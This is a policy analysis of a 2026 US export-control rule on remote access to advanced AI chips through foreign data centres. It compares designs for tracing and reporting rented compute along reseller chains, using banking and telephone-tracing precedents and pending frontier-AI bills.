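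The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the new rule in mid-November. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits on shipments. (An executive order now requires the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Framework and tightens checks on factories that make advanced chips for foreign designers.

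### What the rule requires

The new control is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. A company needs a licence under it when all of the following are true:

- It is exporting advanced chips or computers that contain them, sending them from one foreign country to another, or changing their user or use within a foreign country.
- It has "knowledge" that the chips will be used in a data centre that provides "significant" computing power, meaning more than 12,000,000 units of *total processing performance* (TPP), the US export-control measure of a chip's computing power.
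- The data centre provides that power "to or for" companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. China, including Hong Kong, is one of these.

As in the 2024 proposal, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that a fact is true. A seller that asks sensible questions and receives a convincing lie probably doesn't have that knowledge.

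The words "to or for" widen the test beyond a data centre's own customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers to "direct or indirect access", which would cover a Chinese developer that rents through a reseller. "For" seems to cover a contractor in another country that trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf. The Chinese company might then never log in to the servers, and its name might appear only in the contractor's files.

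Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains how the control continues to apply to chips after their first sale. Suppose a data centre in Brazil buys chips for local customers and a year later starts renting them to a Chinese developer on a large scale. That change of use now requires a licence, even though the chips haven't moved. Whoever makes the change, such as the owner or operator, has to apply, even if they had no part in the original purchase.

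The rule also applies to products that contain covered chips. US export rules normally don't apply to a foreign-made product if only a small share of its value is American. That exemption isn't available here, so a server assembled abroad with a covered chip is still subject to the rule.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that a shop or social network shows each user, because BIS doesn't think they pose the same threat. It also seems not to cover a Chinese developer renting servers in Virginia. Although the rule applies to data centres "wherever located", its legal triggers are exports and changes within foreign countries, and BIS describes its target as computing power in foreign data centres. The 2024 proposal would have made the American provider identify such a developer.

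A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if someone files the required reports. The exemption applies only to this destination requirement, so an American cloud company could ship chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence but would still need one to rent out more than 12,000,000 TPP there to Chinese customers.

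### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

The Bureau of Industry and Security made total processing performance (TPP) its main measure of a chip in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). TPP is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 peaks at about 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so its TPP is about 15,800. The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their TPPs, according to a copy of the export regulations on CustomsMobile.

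The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

At 40% utilisation, running all year, those chips perform about a tenth of a 10^26 run:

760 × 0.99 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 operations

The result would be nearly the same for most other chips used in 16-bit arithmetic, since 12,000,000 TPP usually corresponds to a peak of about 7.5 × 10^17 such operations a second. The threshold would be reached by 300 of Nvidia's B200s, Blackwell chips with a TPP of about 40,000 each, or by 200 of the newer B300s, at about 60,000 each. The B300's TPP is higher because the measure uses whichever kind of arithmetic gives the highest figure, and the B300 is unusually fast at 4-bit operations. A developer that trained in 8-bit arithmetic could do about twice as many operations on the same hardware, because each operation has half as many bits.

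A customer exactly at the threshold would need almost 13 months to reach the European Union's 10^25 operations, and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The threshold is also much lower than earlier American ones. President Biden's 2023 executive order set its threshold for computing clusters about 130 times higher. The AI Diffusion Framework would have let a buyer receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year under one of its exceptions, according to Export Compliance Daily. That is about 1,700 H100s, more than twice the new threshold.

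Most of the large arrangements described so far would exceed it many times over. The table uses 40,000 TPP for each Blackwell chip, except the B300s in Qingyang.

| Arrangement | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech in Jakarta | 2,300 Blackwells | 92 million | 7.7 |
| Moonshot's reported talks in Europe | 8,000, if Blackwells | 320 million | 27 |
| The four-contract example | 25,000 H100s | 395 million | 33 |
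| Speedmatrix's space at DayOne, if full | 10,800 Blackwells | 432 million | 36 |
| Vast.ai custom cluster | 500 H100s | 7.9 million | 0.7 |
| Servers in Qingyang | 256 B300s | 15 million | 1.3 |

The Qingyang servers are in China, so a seller would have needed a licence to send the chips there in any case. If the same 32 servers were in Malaysia and rented to a Chinese developer, they would be somewhat over the remote-access threshold.

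### Capacity is not training

Because TPP measures a chip's speed, the threshold limits how much computing power a customer can use at once, not how much computing the customer does in total. A customer that rented 700 H100s for three years would stay below the threshold and could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, more than enough to train a model covered by the European Union's rules. A customer that rented 25,000 for a week would be far above the threshold but could perform only about 6 × 10^24 operations.

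BIS wants to limit both the training and the running of advanced models, so its rule doesn't need to distinguish between them. If a Chinese company used 2,000 H100s abroad only to answer users' questions, its provider would still need a licence. A regulator trying to verify a developer's training compute could learn from that licence roughly how much the developer could have trained there, but would need billing records to see how long the developer had the chips.

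The type of work matters mainly for the recommender exemption, which could be difficult to check. A social media company with a Chinese parent might use the same cluster to train a recommender system and a language model, and the data centre would have to know which was running. On bare-metal servers, the customer holds the job logs. The classifiers described earlier would not help, because they try to separate training from inference and both of these jobs are training. The customer's statement might be the only evidence, and a Chinese developer could try to hide a language model by claiming to train a recommender system.

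It is uncertain whose computing power counts towards the total. BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" from a listed country and in another to computing power for "companies". If the limit applies to each customer, a data centre could rent 500 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies without a licence. If it applies to all of them together, two such rentals would exceed it. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing that serves such customers from the rest, which makes more sense under the second reading.

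That kind of separation would help with attribution. If an operator put all its Chinese customers in one building, a power meter there would measure only their work, and an inspector would have a short list of tenants to consider.

#### Linked data centres

The rule adds up the chips in *linked data centres* to stop an operator from staying under the limit by spreading a customer over several sites. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites whose network connections let them pool their hardware, share work and keep copies of the same data, as if they were a single facility. The definition fits a cloud company that runs several buildings as one system, but it fits less well when the customer connects the sites itself.

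Suppose a developer rents 735 H100s from each of 34 unrelated companies and uses pooled training to train one model on all of them over the internet. It would have the same 25,000 chips as in the four-contract example, although slow connections would leave them idle some of the time. No operator would supply more than 11.6 million TPP, and none would have linked its facility to another. BIS might argue that the customer's software joined the sites into a whole, but no operator could have knowledge of that without knowing about the other 33. Morrison Foerster says companies should send comments on the threshold and the method of aggregation.

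### How the rule treats a rental chain

The rule has a better ownership test than the 2024 proposal, which focused on individual owners and might never have linked affiliate E to developer D. The new test depends on where E's ultimate parent has its headquarters. If D is in Shanghai and E is its subsidiary in Singapore, E counts as a Chinese customer.

To find the parent, BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" that covers direct and indirect ownership or control. This goes further than the licence test, because a minority shareholder in China doesn't make a company's ultimate parent Chinese. Ownership can still be hard to establish, as the dispute over Megaspeed's owners showed. As the test is worded, a developer could also fall outside the rule by moving its headquarters and parent company out of China while keeping its engineers there.

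BIS took a similar approach to its blacklist with the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. The rule was in force for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and is now suspended until 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). For now, a data centre has to identify a customer's parent under the remote-access rule, even where a supplier screening the same customer against the blacklist might only need to check its name.

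The company required to get a licence may not know that it needs one, because another company has the relevant information. Suppose the 25,000 H100s in the four-contract example are in Malaysia, and D is a Chinese developer renting 15,000 of them through its affiliate E.

| Company | Part in the chain | When it would need a licence | What it would normally know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | Sells the chips to A | If it knows of the Chinese use when it sells | A's name and perhaps its plans |
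| A | Owns the chips and leases them to B | If it knowingly lets their use change | B's name |
| B | Operates the servers and rents them to D and C | If it knowingly starts serving D or E | D's identity, and that C is a customer |
| C | Resells to E without owning hardware | Unclear | E's name, and its parent if C asks |

C is the difficult case because it neither owns the chips nor runs the data centre. The rule places the duty on the owner, the operator "or other party making the transfer", and a licence to transfer chips is an awkward requirement for a company that has only a contract for computing time. BIS could say that C causes the change in use when it signs up E. If it doesn't, the duty falls on B, which would have to get the names of E and its owners from C. B can require this in its contract, as CoreWeave required its approval for any resale by OpenAI, and has a strong reason to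 do so because B may now need a licence for C's customers.

The rule does nothing comparable for a chain that ends outside the listed countries. If D were French, none of the four sellers would have any duty under section 744.24, however large the training run. The sellers also have no duty under that section when OpenAI uses CoreWeave's servers through Microsoft and Google. A provider that is sure its customers aren't from a listed country doesn't have to find out which of them trains models.

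The rule creates no general requirement to report who used how many chip-hours, even for Chinese customers. A provider only has to establish that a customer's parent is in China. It can then turn the customer away, and it has no reason to give anyone the customer's name. Moonshot's abandoned deal in Indonesia, reported the week of the rule, may be an example. It became public because two people spoke to a reporter.

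### Licences and the records they create

A company that wants to keep a Chinese customer has to apply to BIS for a license, and its application could be valuable evidence. BIS will consider applications case by case and has not announced a presumption of refusal. An applicant would presumably have to identify the customer and say how many chips are involved and where they are. BIS could also attach conditions, such as regular reports of hours used. A licensed Chinese developer's use of rented chips might then be easier to cross-check than an American developer's.

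Providers that already had such customers before the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to keep serving them, or "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to a neocloud that depends on new Nvidia chips. The deadline should give BIS its first list of existing arrangements, although the list will leave out any provider that ends the service in time. The unnamed party in Thailand that allegedly supplied Moonshot could drop it as a customer by the deadline and file nothing, and BIS would not get the records that might show who trained Kimi K3. A separate 30-day allowance protects some shipments already in transit.

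BIS requires more detail about remote users under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, which made it possible to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 in China under licence. Applicants must list remote users who are in restricted countries or have an ultimate parent there, so the government holds a document naming these end users. The company that receives the chips must also use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users. These requirements apply only to chips that a company applies to ship to China.

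The nearest thing to routine reporting in the November rule is part of the exemption for American companies in the five high-risk countries. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes monthly reports by these companies, while Morrison Foerster describes reports by whoever exports or transfers the chips. In either case, BIS would learn where the chips went and which American company received them. This would help investigators compile a list of data centres, the starting point they lacked with Kimi K3, but it wouldn't show who rented the chips after they arrived.

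BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or blacklisting of the companies involved. A government in Southeast Asia that wanted to avoid these measures could require data centres on its territory to identify their customers. That government would be better placed than BIS to demand records from a local reseller like C, though it might not share what it found.

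### Limits set by chip sellers

Chip sellers have also set their own conditions. Nvidia capped how much Chinese business its partners could do, and sellers later began refusing any. These private limits can be stricter than the law, which allows rentals below 12,000,000 TPP and larger ones with a licence. A seller can also stop supplying a customer without having to prove anything.

A cap affects record-keeping differently from a refusal, because to stay under a cap a partner has to work out which of its customers are Chinese and how much each one buys. Those are two of the facts missing from most rental chains, and Nvidia could ask for them. If the partner measured its Chinese business in revenue, the figures would only roughly indicate compute use, like CoreWeave's disclosures to investors, because prices vary and customers pay for idle chips.

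Under a complete refusal, the partner needs only a yes or no for each customer. An honest Chinese developer goes elsewhere and leaves no record with the partner, while a dishonest one has more reason to use a shell company. A partner that later discovers the deception could lose its chip supply by admitting it. The legal rule is better in this respect, because a provider that finds a Chinese parent behind a customer can apply for a licence.

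A seller also could not easily enforce either limit along a chain of resellers. Nvidia has a contract with its partner and perhaps some influence over the partner's customers, but it may never have dealt with a reseller two steps further on. Nvidia would depend on each company to pass its conditions on to the next, which the 2024 proposal did not require foreign resellers to do.

### Objections and the question of legal authority

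The rule pleased members of Congress who had criticised the old position. *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), a statement from the House Select Committee on the CCP, described it as a rule "to block" Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely. That overstates the rule's effect, because it has a size threshold and allows for licences.

In February, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) noted that Washington had reopened a route for H200 sales to China just as Congress was becoming more interested in restricting remote access. It argued that the two developments sent "mixed signals" about US aims. The November rule resolves only part of this inconsistency, because a Chinese developer may still obtain H200s at home under one licensing policy while its provider in Malaysia applies under another.

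Some of the criticism concerns how the rule was made. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web. BIS staff will have to interpret terms such as "linked" and "for" that others drafted. Companies also had little time to prepare, because the rule took effect three days after BIS filed it. The 2018 law behind the export controls allows BIS to impose changes without consulting the public first. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, so most of the industry's formal objections are probably still to come.

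According to Morrison Foerster, BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" in the rule about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Providers had relied for years on the 2009 opinion, which the new rule narrows but does not entirely reverse, according to Wiley. If providers fear that BIS now regards their old rentals as violations, they have a reason to say as little as possible about them. Their silence would make attribution harder, because the records that would show who trained the models now in use date from 2025 and 2026.

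This reflects doubt about how far BIS's powers extend. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it regulate exports, reexports and transfers of items, along with certain end uses, but renting out a server does not transfer an item in the ordinary sense. The November rule therefore attaches the licence to the chips and treats a new kind of customer as a change in their use. The legal argument for this is strongest when a seller ships new chips to a data centre operator that already has a Chinese tenant lined up, as Indosat reportedly did. It is weaker when the chips have been in the building for two years and only the rental contract is new, and a provider facing a penalty in that situation would have good reason to challenge the rule.

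The Remote Access Security Act would largely remove that doubt. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*), but the Senate had not passed it by August. It would amend the 2018 act so that BIS could control foreign adversaries' remote access to restricted technology through cloud services. With that power, BIS could regulate the rental contract and impose a duty directly on C, which has E's name but no chips to transfer. It could also set its threshold in chip-hours, which providers already record for billing. The bill concerns access by foreign adversaries, though, so a duty to report what American or European developers rent would need a different law.

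## Ways to divide reporting duties along a rental chain

A law that covered American and European developers as well as Chinese ones would have to specify which company in a rental chain reports what. The four-contract example is useful for comparing the options. In it, A leases 70 million chip-hours to B, the cloud company that runs the servers. B rents 28 million of them to developer D and 42 million to reseller C, which rents its share to E, a company D controls. A rule that works should lead a regulator to attribute all 70 million chip-hours to D.

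### Five designs on the same chain

The simplest rule would require the company that runs the hardware to report its direct customers. B would report 28 million hours for D and 42 million for C. The total would be right, because only one company reports each machine, but the report would show only 28 million hours for D and list the rest of D's hours under the reseller, C. Lawmakers would also have to define the operator carefully, because if the duty fell on the owner of the chips, A would report 70 million hours for B and nothing for D.

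A rule could instead require each seller to bind the next by contract. A would require B to identify its customers, B would require the same of C, and C would have to pass the requirement on to any reseller it supplied. Each company would keep its own records. A regulator that asked B about D would find 28 million hours. To reach 70 million, it would have to ask B for a list of its resellers and then ask C for its customers, and C would need to have recorded that D controls E. This approach suits an investigator who already suspects something, but it is less useful for routine checks because nobody files anything until someone asks.

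Under last-seller reporting, the company that sells to the end user files the report, and the sellers above it confirm that it has done so. B would report 28 million hours for D. C would report 42 million for E and name D as E's parent. The regulator would add the two and get 70 million. Nobody would count an hour twice, because sellers don't report what they sell to other sellers. Every buyer would have to declare how much it resells, and C would have to find out who owns E. The sellers above should also confirm the amounts, because if B only confirmed that C files reports, C could report 30 million hours and leave out the other 12 million.

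The developer could also list its own suppliers, with each supplier confirming the amount. D would declare 28 million hours from B and 42 million that E bought from C. These add up to 70 million, and nobody has to research E's owners because D already knows them. The weakness is that D could leave E's contract off the list. B would still confirm the 28 million, and D would pass the check after declaring 40% of its compute.

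The last option is to pass an identifier along the chain, which could identify either the contract or the training run. If it identifies the contract, A might give its lease to B the number 7. B's sales would then be 7-1 (to D) and 7-2 (to C), and C's sale to E would be 7-2-1. A regulator could avoid double counting by ignoring every contract that has another beneath it, but it would still not know that D and E are connected. If the number identifies the training run, D would register the run, receive a number and quote it on every order, including E's, and C would quote it to B. All 70 million hours would then carry the same number. A reseller that buys capacity before it has a customer would have to add the number later.

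| Design | Chip-hours found for D | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Operator reports its direct customers | 28 million | Customers use the chips themselves |
| Each seller binds the next by contract | 28 million, or 70 million after a trace | Every contract passes the duty on, and someone has reason to trace |
| Last seller reports, others confirm | 70 million | C files a report and knows that D controls E |
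| Developer lists its suppliers | 70 million | D lists all of them |
| Contract number | 28 million | Every seller extends the number |
| Run number | 70 million | D and E quote it on every order |

These results assume that everyone cooperates. The next table shows what happens if C files nothing, perhaps because its country has no such rules, and, separately, if D hides its control of E.

| Design | C files nothing | D hides its control of E |
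|---|---|---|
| Operator reports | 28 million for D, 42 million for C | The same |
| Contracts | The trace stops at C | 28 million for D, 42 million for E |
| Last seller reports | 28 million for D, 42 million unexplained at C | 28 million for D, 42 million for E |
| Developer lists suppliers | 70 million declared, 28 million confirmed | 28 million declared and confirmed |
| Run number | 70 million, from B's records | 28 million for D, 42 million under another number or none |

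The run number works best when a reseller stays silent, because B's own records would show what D's run used. No design works when the owner is hidden, but the developer's list does worst in that case because it gives the regulator two matching figures and no reason to look further. Last-seller reports would at least record 42 million hours under E's name, which a later investigation could find.

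Last-seller reports and developers' lists work well together because they fail in different circumstances. If C doesn't report, it still appears on D's list, and if D omits C, E and perhaps its parent still appear in C's report. The 42 million hours are missing from D's total only if D leaves them off its list and C either doesn't report or fails to find out who owns E.

### How banks handle other banks' customers

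Governments often give private companies this kind of duty. Heim and colleagues mention airlines, which have to verify passengers' identities, keep records and sometimes refuse boarding. Banking is a closer parallel, because a payment can pass through several banks that each know only part of its history. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets international standards against money laundering, and national regulators put them into effect (Mayer Brown, 2025).

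FATF's Recommendation 13 deals with *correspondent accounts*, which one bank holds for another so that the second bank's customers can pay people abroad. Before opening a cross-border account, a bank must learn about the other bank's business, reputation and supervision, assess its controls against money laundering, and get approval from its own senior managers. It doesn't normally have to identify the other bank's customers. If those customers can use the account directly, though, it must also satisfy itself that the other bank has checked them and can supply the details on request.

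E is in much the same position as those customers, because it works directly on B's servers through C's account. If B followed the banking rule, it would not need a file on E, but it would have to be sure that C had one and could produce it. Banks must also refuse correspondent accounts to *shell banks*, which have no physical presence and do not belong to a supervised group. A similar ban would stop a cloud company from supplying a reseller that exists only on paper.

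Recommendation 17 lets a bank rely on another firm's customer checks if that firm is itself supervised. The bank must get the basic facts immediately and be able to get copies of the documents without delay, and it remains responsible if the checks are faulty. If B were similarly responsible for C's mistakes, it would have a strong reason to choose its resellers carefully. But nobody supervises compute resellers as governments supervise banks, so B would have little besides C's word to base that choice on.

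Recommendation 16, often called the *travel rule*, is the closest thing to an identifier that passes down a chain. It requires banks to send information about the payer along with the payment. In the United States the duty begins at $3,000, according to Mayer Brown. FATF revised the standard in June 2025 to make the information in payment messages more consistent and show more clearly who is sending and receiving money (FATF, 2025). For cross-border payments between individuals above 1,000 dollars or euros, the message will include a name, address and date of birth, according to the law blog Regulation Tomorrow. The revision also specifies that the chain starts with the institution that takes the customer's instruction. For compute, that would be C, which takes E's order, so C would attach the details and B would pass them on.

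FATF's revision of the Travel Rule followed two years of talks and more than 300 consultation responses, and institutions have until the end of 2030 to comply, according to CGAP's *The FATF's Revised Travel Rule*. FATF was still consulting on guidance in June 2026, the law firm A&O Shearman reported in *FATF consults on guidance to increase payment transparency* (2026). The process took this long even though the rule already existed and the industry already had a shared message format. Cloud companies have no common format for orders, but there are far fewer of them than banks.

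The evidence on how well the banking standards work is mixed. FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% in 2012. But the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze only about 0.2% of criminal money. That figure is old and reflects the work of police and courts as well as banks, so it doesn't measure how often a bank can name a payer, but it does show that good records achieve little unless someone acts on them.

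The standards have also led banks to drop partners whose customers they found too expensive or risky to vouch for. The number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, according to the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, a group of central banks, though low profits were also a cause. Cloud companies that were responsible for their resellers' mistakes might do the same and sell only to the largest resellers.

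### How telephone companies trace a call

A US phone call can also pass through several companies, and each may know only the company that handed it the call. Fraudsters exploited this by placing automated calls through small carriers, often from abroad. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, responded with rules that resemble several of the designs above.

In 2022 the FCC put two duties on carriers that bring foreign calls into the United States, and in May 2023 it extended them to carriers in general. Carriers must respond within 24 hours to a request to trace a call, and they must take "reasonable and effective steps" to make sure the company handing them calls isn't using their network for large volumes of illegal traffic. An industry group led by the trade association USTelecom does most of the tracing. It asks the carrier that delivered the call which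 company the call came from, then asks that company the same question, and so on until it reaches the caller.

An investigator could trace a server in the same way. Starting from A, the owner of the chips, the investigator would need answers from A, B and C to reach E. At 24 hours each, that would take three days, whereas reporters have been trying to identify the suppliers behind Kimi K3 since July. Each company would name only its own customer, so none would see the whole chain.

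Congress also ordered carriers in 2019 to adopt a system of digital signatures called STIR/SHAKEN. The carrier where a call begins signs it and attaches one of three grades. The top grade means the carrier knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number. The middle grade means it knows the customer but has not confirmed that right, and the lowest means it is only passing the call on. The signature also carries an identifier for the call's origin that only the company that issued it can interpret.

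Compute sellers could copy both features. An order could carry a grade showing whether the seller had verified the end user, only the next buyer, or nobody. B could then limit large orders with the lowest grade. A meaningless identifier would let C link B's servers to E without revealing E's identity to B.

In telephony, the number of automated calls Americans received fell by only 10%, from about 58.5 billion in 2019 to 52.8 billion in 2024, according to the call-blocking company YouMail, although the count includes lawful calls such as appointment reminders. Action against particular operations has worked much better. In July 2022 the FCC told carriers to stop carrying traffic from a group behind billions of car-warranty calls, and it later reported that such calls had fallen by 99%.

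Tracing a large training run is more like tracing the car-warranty operation than unwanted calls in general. The run needs thousands of chips for months, so an investigator has time to trace it while it is still going. A run pooled from many small rentals would be harder to trace, like callers who keep changing carriers.

The signatures travel only over internet-based networks, so a call loses its signature when it crosses older equipment. The software company TransNexus found that fewer than half of calls still had one on arrival in 2024. A compute run number would be lost in the same way if one marketplace in the middle of a chain failed to pass it on. A signature also shows only which carrier vouched for a call, so a careless carrier can sign a fraudulent one.

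### Secrecy between resellers and suppliers

A reseller's customer list is often its most valuable asset, and its supplier may be a competitor. CoreWeave sells to OpenAI directly and, according to Reuters, also supplies it through Google. If Google had to tell CoreWeave what it sells to OpenAI and when the contract ends, CoreWeave would know when to make a rival offer. The 2024 US proposal would have created this problem for foreign resellers, because their reports on large training runs would have gone through their American suppliers.

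The reseller, C, could instead report to the regulator. It would send E's name, E's parent and the 42 million hours, and get back a receipt showing only the number of its contract with B and the hours reported. C would give the receipt to B, which could check that it covered all 42 million hours and would have grounds to stop service if it didn't. B would never see E's name. This would also avoid much of the antitrust problem that Egan and Heim raised about competing providers sharing information.

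It would leave the regulator with a list of who rents how much from whom across the industry, which would interest hackers and competitors. The telephone model reduces that risk because the records stay with the companies until someone asks for a trace. But it gives up the routine check, and a regulator that doesn't suspect a developer may never ask for one. For very large runs the list would be short, perhaps a few dozen developers, and protecting it seems worth the effort.

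### Costs for small firms

Identity checks cost a small reseller proportionally more than they cost Google. The usual remedy is a size threshold, which should apply to the order rather than the seller, because a small seller can supply much of a training run. In the example, C is probably the smallest seller, and it supplied 60% of the run.

The FCC learned something similar. It gave small carriers until mid-2023 to adopt signatures, two years longer than it gave large ones. It then shortened that extension by a year for small carriers without their own networks, because they were responsible for a large share of the illegal calls. These carriers closely resemble compute resellers that own no hardware.

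A reporting threshold on orders could be fairly high. One per cent of a 10^26-operation run is about 700,000 H100-hours, or 80 chips running for a year. At SF Compute's lowest price of $1.92 an hour, that would cost about $1.3 million. A seller with no customer of that size would file nothing. But this threshold would miss the run of 10^25 operations split across fifty clusters, where each seller supplies about 138,000 hours. Catching those rentals would take a threshold nearer 100,000 hours, or about $190,000, which would also cover many ordinary businesses. A regulator might reasonably start with the higher threshold while pooled runs remain small.

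### Links in other countries

The American telephone rules reach foreign carriers through the American companies that deal with them. Since 2023, US carriers have been allowed to accept calls showing American numbers directly from a foreign carrier only if that carrier is listed in an FCC database. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 companies from the database at once, and other companies then had to refuse their calls. Under a similar rule, B could sell large amounts of capacity to C, wherever C was, only if C had registered and filed its reports.

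B is well placed to enforce this. Egan and Heim point out that a provider can switch off a customer's access at any time, whereas a government can't take back a chip after it is exported. This works only if a company higher up the chain is subject to the law. An American rule on cloud companies, for example, would not have covered INF Tech's rental from Indosat. The November 2026 rule covers such cases by attaching conditions to the chips, and its test of the ultimate parent could also be used for reports.

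C's government might also forbid it from sending customer information to a foreign regulator. FATF requires countries to keep their financial secrecy laws from obstructing its standards, and more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to following them. No such agreement exists for compute, and Heim and colleagues consider adoption by several countries essential to their scheme. Until there is one, the developer's list is the most practical option across borders, because a developer that sells its models in Europe or California has a reason to answer regulators there, wherever it rents its chips.

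### Customer privacy

A report for a cross-check needs only the customer's name and parent company, the type of chip, the hours and the dates. It doesn't need the customer's code or data, or the logs of IP addresses that the 2024 proposal would have required. With a threshold of 700,000 chip-hours, nearly all the reported customers would be companies. The payment rules are much more intrusive, since they attach a person's home address to a transfer of just over 1,000 dollars.

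The developer's list would also ease the conflict that trade associations saw between the 2024 training reports and the Stored Communications Act, because the developer could consent to its suppliers' disclosures when it named them. Last-seller reports don't depend on the developer's cooperation, so Congress would probably need to write a clear exception to the Act for them.

### What the 2026 bills and existing laws require

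The frontier AI laws passed so far focus on developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to them, according to CSIS. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training compute and to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. It places no duty on the companies that rent them the chips. The closest provision requires suppliers of tools and services for "high-risk" AI systems to agree in writing to share necessary information with the system's developer. This is a contract duty like those described above, but it has a different purpose.

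The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, follows the same pattern, and none of its 22 definitions covers a compute provider. Its compute threshold is 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its transparency duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates has had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development within three years. At $5 a chip-hour, D's run would have cost about $350 million, so D could cross the compute threshold and still not be subject to those duties.

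The spending test also depends on the link between D and E. The July text defines an affiliate as a company that controls another "through an intermediary", which, read literally, might exclude a subsidiary that D owns directly. This looks like a drafting error, but a developer's lawyers would notice it.

Other parts of the bill could support a cross-check. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would receive developers' registrations, according to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Trahan (2026), and large developers would have to hire independent auditors. The registration form could ask developers to list their suppliers. An auditor would have to look at invoices to confirm the $1 billion in spending, and compute is probably the largest item on them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, reported that Representative Lori Trahan's November revision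 allowed states to exceed the bill's standard.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also direct it at developers. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency from frontier laboratories, but doesn't mention compute providers. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December to oversee the most advanced AI development, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, as Hashim and colleagues explain. The regulator would have considerable power over developers, because it could refuse to consider an application without a full list of suppliers and their confirmations.

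An earlier Senate bill, Mitt Romney's *S. 5616* (2024), reached further down the supply chain and defined a "covered data center". It was introduced in December 2024 and lapsed two weeks later when that Congress ended.

None of the three 2026 bills would override stronger state laws, so California could still revive the duties on compute providers that its governor vetoed with SB 1047. California's latest proposals include emergency shutdowns, which the state could enforce only if it knew whose servers a model was running on. A rival federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It could block a state law requiring cloud companies to keep records if courts saw that law as regulating model development.

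### Who supports which design

Heim and colleagues come closest to operator reporting. They focus on the companies that own and run data centres, and want them to record and check customers who reach frontier scale, American as well as foreign. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal relied on contracts to cover foreign resellers, but would have made American resellers report large training runs themselves, as in last-seller reporting. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that infrastructure owners may not hold the end customer's details, which is a good argument for giving the duty to the last seller.

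BSA suggested that foreign customers report their own compute. This is the developer's list without a supplier's confirmation of the amount, which is what makes the list useful. Casper and colleagues' itemised accounts of training compute would supply most of the missing detail if developers also named the company that billed them for each item. None of these groups proposed a run number, although payments and telephone calls already carry something similar.
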